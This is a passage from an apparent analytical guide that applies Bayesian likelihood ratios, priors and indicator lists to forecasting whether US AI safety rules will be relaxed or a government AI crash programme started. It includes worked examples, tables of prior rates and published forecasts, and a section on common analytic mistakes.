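| The White House asks Congress to cut the testing centre's budget | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| A committee votes to write the centre into law | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Multiplying 1 to 9 by 3, 2 and 0.5 gives odds of 3 to 9. That is three chances in 12, or 25%.

This calculation treats the events as independent, which they may not be. If one meeting in the White House produced both the draft and the budget request, the request is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. Once the draft has leaked, the analyst might expect a budget request with a probability of 60% if the change is coming and 45% if it isn't. The request's ratio is then 1.33, so the draft and the request together multiply the odds by 4 instead of 6. The odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the request added no evidence beyond the draft, the probability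 would be 14%.

The prior matters at least as much as the treatment of shared causes.

| Prior | Result if the events are independent | Result if the draft and the budget request share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 18% |
| 20% | 43% | 33% |

The estimate also needs adjusting when evidence may not be genuine. The draft alone, if genuine, would raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. If the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that it is genuine, and that a fake would leave the estimate at 10%, the new estimate is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10%, or 20.5%.

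Evidence also weakens with age. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an honest assurance describes only current policy, which a government can change. Similarly, a draft order still unsigned after six months should count for less than it did when it leaked. One simple method is to take the square root of its likelihood ratio every six months, so that 3 falls to 1.7 and then to 1.3.

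Some events cause a decision instead of revealing one. In 1962 President Kennedy warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to deter the shipments. An analyst applying the formula mechanically might raise the odds of missiles after such warnings, reasoning that they were more likely if missiles were on their way. For this kind of evidence, Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be now if they had been 1 to 1 beforehand. Lobbyists' phone calls and companies' appeals for a slowdown should be treated the same way, because they may change a president's mind.

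The main benefit of the method is that people have to write down how much weight they give each sign, so a colleague who disagrees can see exactly where they differ. The arithmetic does not make those judgements more accurate. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* records many limitations and reservations from CIA analysts who later applied the method to the Middle East and other problems.

### Choosing the prior

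The best prior is how often similar rules have been relaxed, but there are very few past cases involving binding duties on frontier developers.

| Rule | Time in force by early December 2026 | Clear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's order | 15 months | Yes, by repeal |
| China's measures on generative AI | 40 months | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 16 months | No |
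| California's SB 53 | 11 months | No |

The rules were in force for a combined 82 months, and one was repealed, which suggests that each rule has about a 14% chance of repeal per year. But if repeals occur at random at a constant rate, the 90% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 50%, and there are no more cases to narrow it.

The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. It rises to 25% without China's measures, which deal mainly with content. It is also about 25% if China's measures are kept and the 18-day export controls on Anthropic are counted as another relaxed rule. Without Biden's order, there are no repeals among the cases, but the record is too short to establish that the chance is zero.

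The analyst then has to adjust the result to the case. Biden's order was revoked after a change of president, and the next presidential election is not until November 2028, so there is reason to go below 14% for the coming year, and 10% is a defensible round number. The prior could be higher for a voluntary arrangement such as early access, because the president can change it without Congress. A 10% chance over a year is about 5% over six months. Because the prior is weak, the analyst should show the result for several starting points, as in the table above.

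### Forecasts of a state crash programme

Forecasters have paid more attention to a government crash programme than to the relaxation of safety rules. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare. Such a recommendation carries no money or legal authority and Congress can ignore it, so it belongs near the speeches in the watch list.

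The most careful forecast comes from a three-hour workshop reported in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered the first AI system to make AI research ten times faster. Assuming this system would appear in the United States by 2035, they gave an average 34% chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

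Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' 28%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories, at 14%, and gave nationalising a company 4%. If the government did lead, they saw a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project, where it would be easier to avoid civilian safety rules.

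The workshop also shows how much a prior depends on the comparison chosen. The organisers gave participants data on 35 American innovations. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* puts the share that came from government-led projects at 23% for past AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with military uses and 78% for megaprojects. Choosing megaprojects instead of past AI systems multiplies the prior odds by about 12, which is twice the combined ratio of 6 for the draft order and budget request in the worked example. Even how to classify a single innovation can be debatable, since governments often pay for projects that private organisations run.

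| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | A US government-led project builds the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold | 34% |
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
| Play-money market | The US or China creates a public AI project worth at least $10 billion | 48% by 2027, 70% by 2029 |

The 20% comes from 82 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). The last row comes from a thinly traded market, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, and its question is the broadest. It covers two countries, and a large project on AI safety would count, so a government could meet its conditions while tightening its rules.

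All three forecasts are about acceleration. To use one to forecast relaxation, an analyst would have to estimate separately how likely such a project is to come with weaker safety rules.

A mention of general AI in a Chinese state plan is weak evidence of a new crash programme, because the idea dates back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan (China Brief, 2025). A single project with its own budget, staff and computing power would be much stronger evidence. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out a "watchboard" for following such work, with lists of indicators and keywords.

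### Common mistakes

An analyst can easily count one event more than once when several outlets cover it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that three senior officials would leave the testing centre for the White House. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had to report informally to a White House office, which is probably the same arrangement. If an analyst gave each of these three stories a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them, the result would be about 3.4 instead of 1.5.

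Grabo tells analysts to file an event under the day it happened, not the day they heard of it. In October, Reuters also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials in April to help run the centre. An analyst who filed the invitation under October could mistake it for a consequence of the White House Accord, when it was made months before the accord existed, around the time a director was removed after four days and Mythos was announced.

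The report from Clayton's group will be better evidence of policy than his remarks to The Wall Street Journal. He told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. In the same interview he said that his group would review existing law and possible steps by Congress, so the first remark alone is not good evidence that he favors speed above all else.

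Non-enforcement is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. The testing centre's budget stayed at $10 million for three years, so there was no cut to notice, even as companies released more and stronger models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre's reports had stopped. An analyst can catch such omissions by listing the evaluations, inspections and reports an agency should produce, with a due date for each, and recording any that don't appear.

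Hindsight makes past signs look clearer than they were. Forecasters can correct for this by writing down every forecast, including forecasts of no change, with its date, its reasons and the ratio for each sign. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into just successes and failures. A single outcome can't show whether a 25% forecast was right, but over many such forecasts, the event should happen about a quarter of the time.

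*Biases in Estimating Probabilities* also describes how working out a detailed scenario makes an event seem more likely, even to trained CIA analysts. Anyone planning to write a detailed scenario about a Chinese breakthrough and an American repeal should therefore set the prior probability before starting, or ask a colleague to set it. Pherson Associates add that indicator lists become outdated and that the people under observation learn what analysts look for. For example, a White House that dislikes leaks may stop circulating drafts.

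Secret programmes are the hardest to detect because governments have good reason to hide them. People often call for secrecy because they fear theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much tighter security, says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. New guards and clearances could therefore be protecting ordinary commercial research or hiding a state project, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

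Finding no trace of a secret programme is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a secret programme has a 20% chance of leaving a visible trace within a year, and misleading traces appear 10% of the time when there is no programme. A year without any trace then lowers a 10% estimate that a programme exists only to about 9%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Grabo advises keeping signs on the list even if analysts are unlikely to detect them, because someone may come across one by luck.
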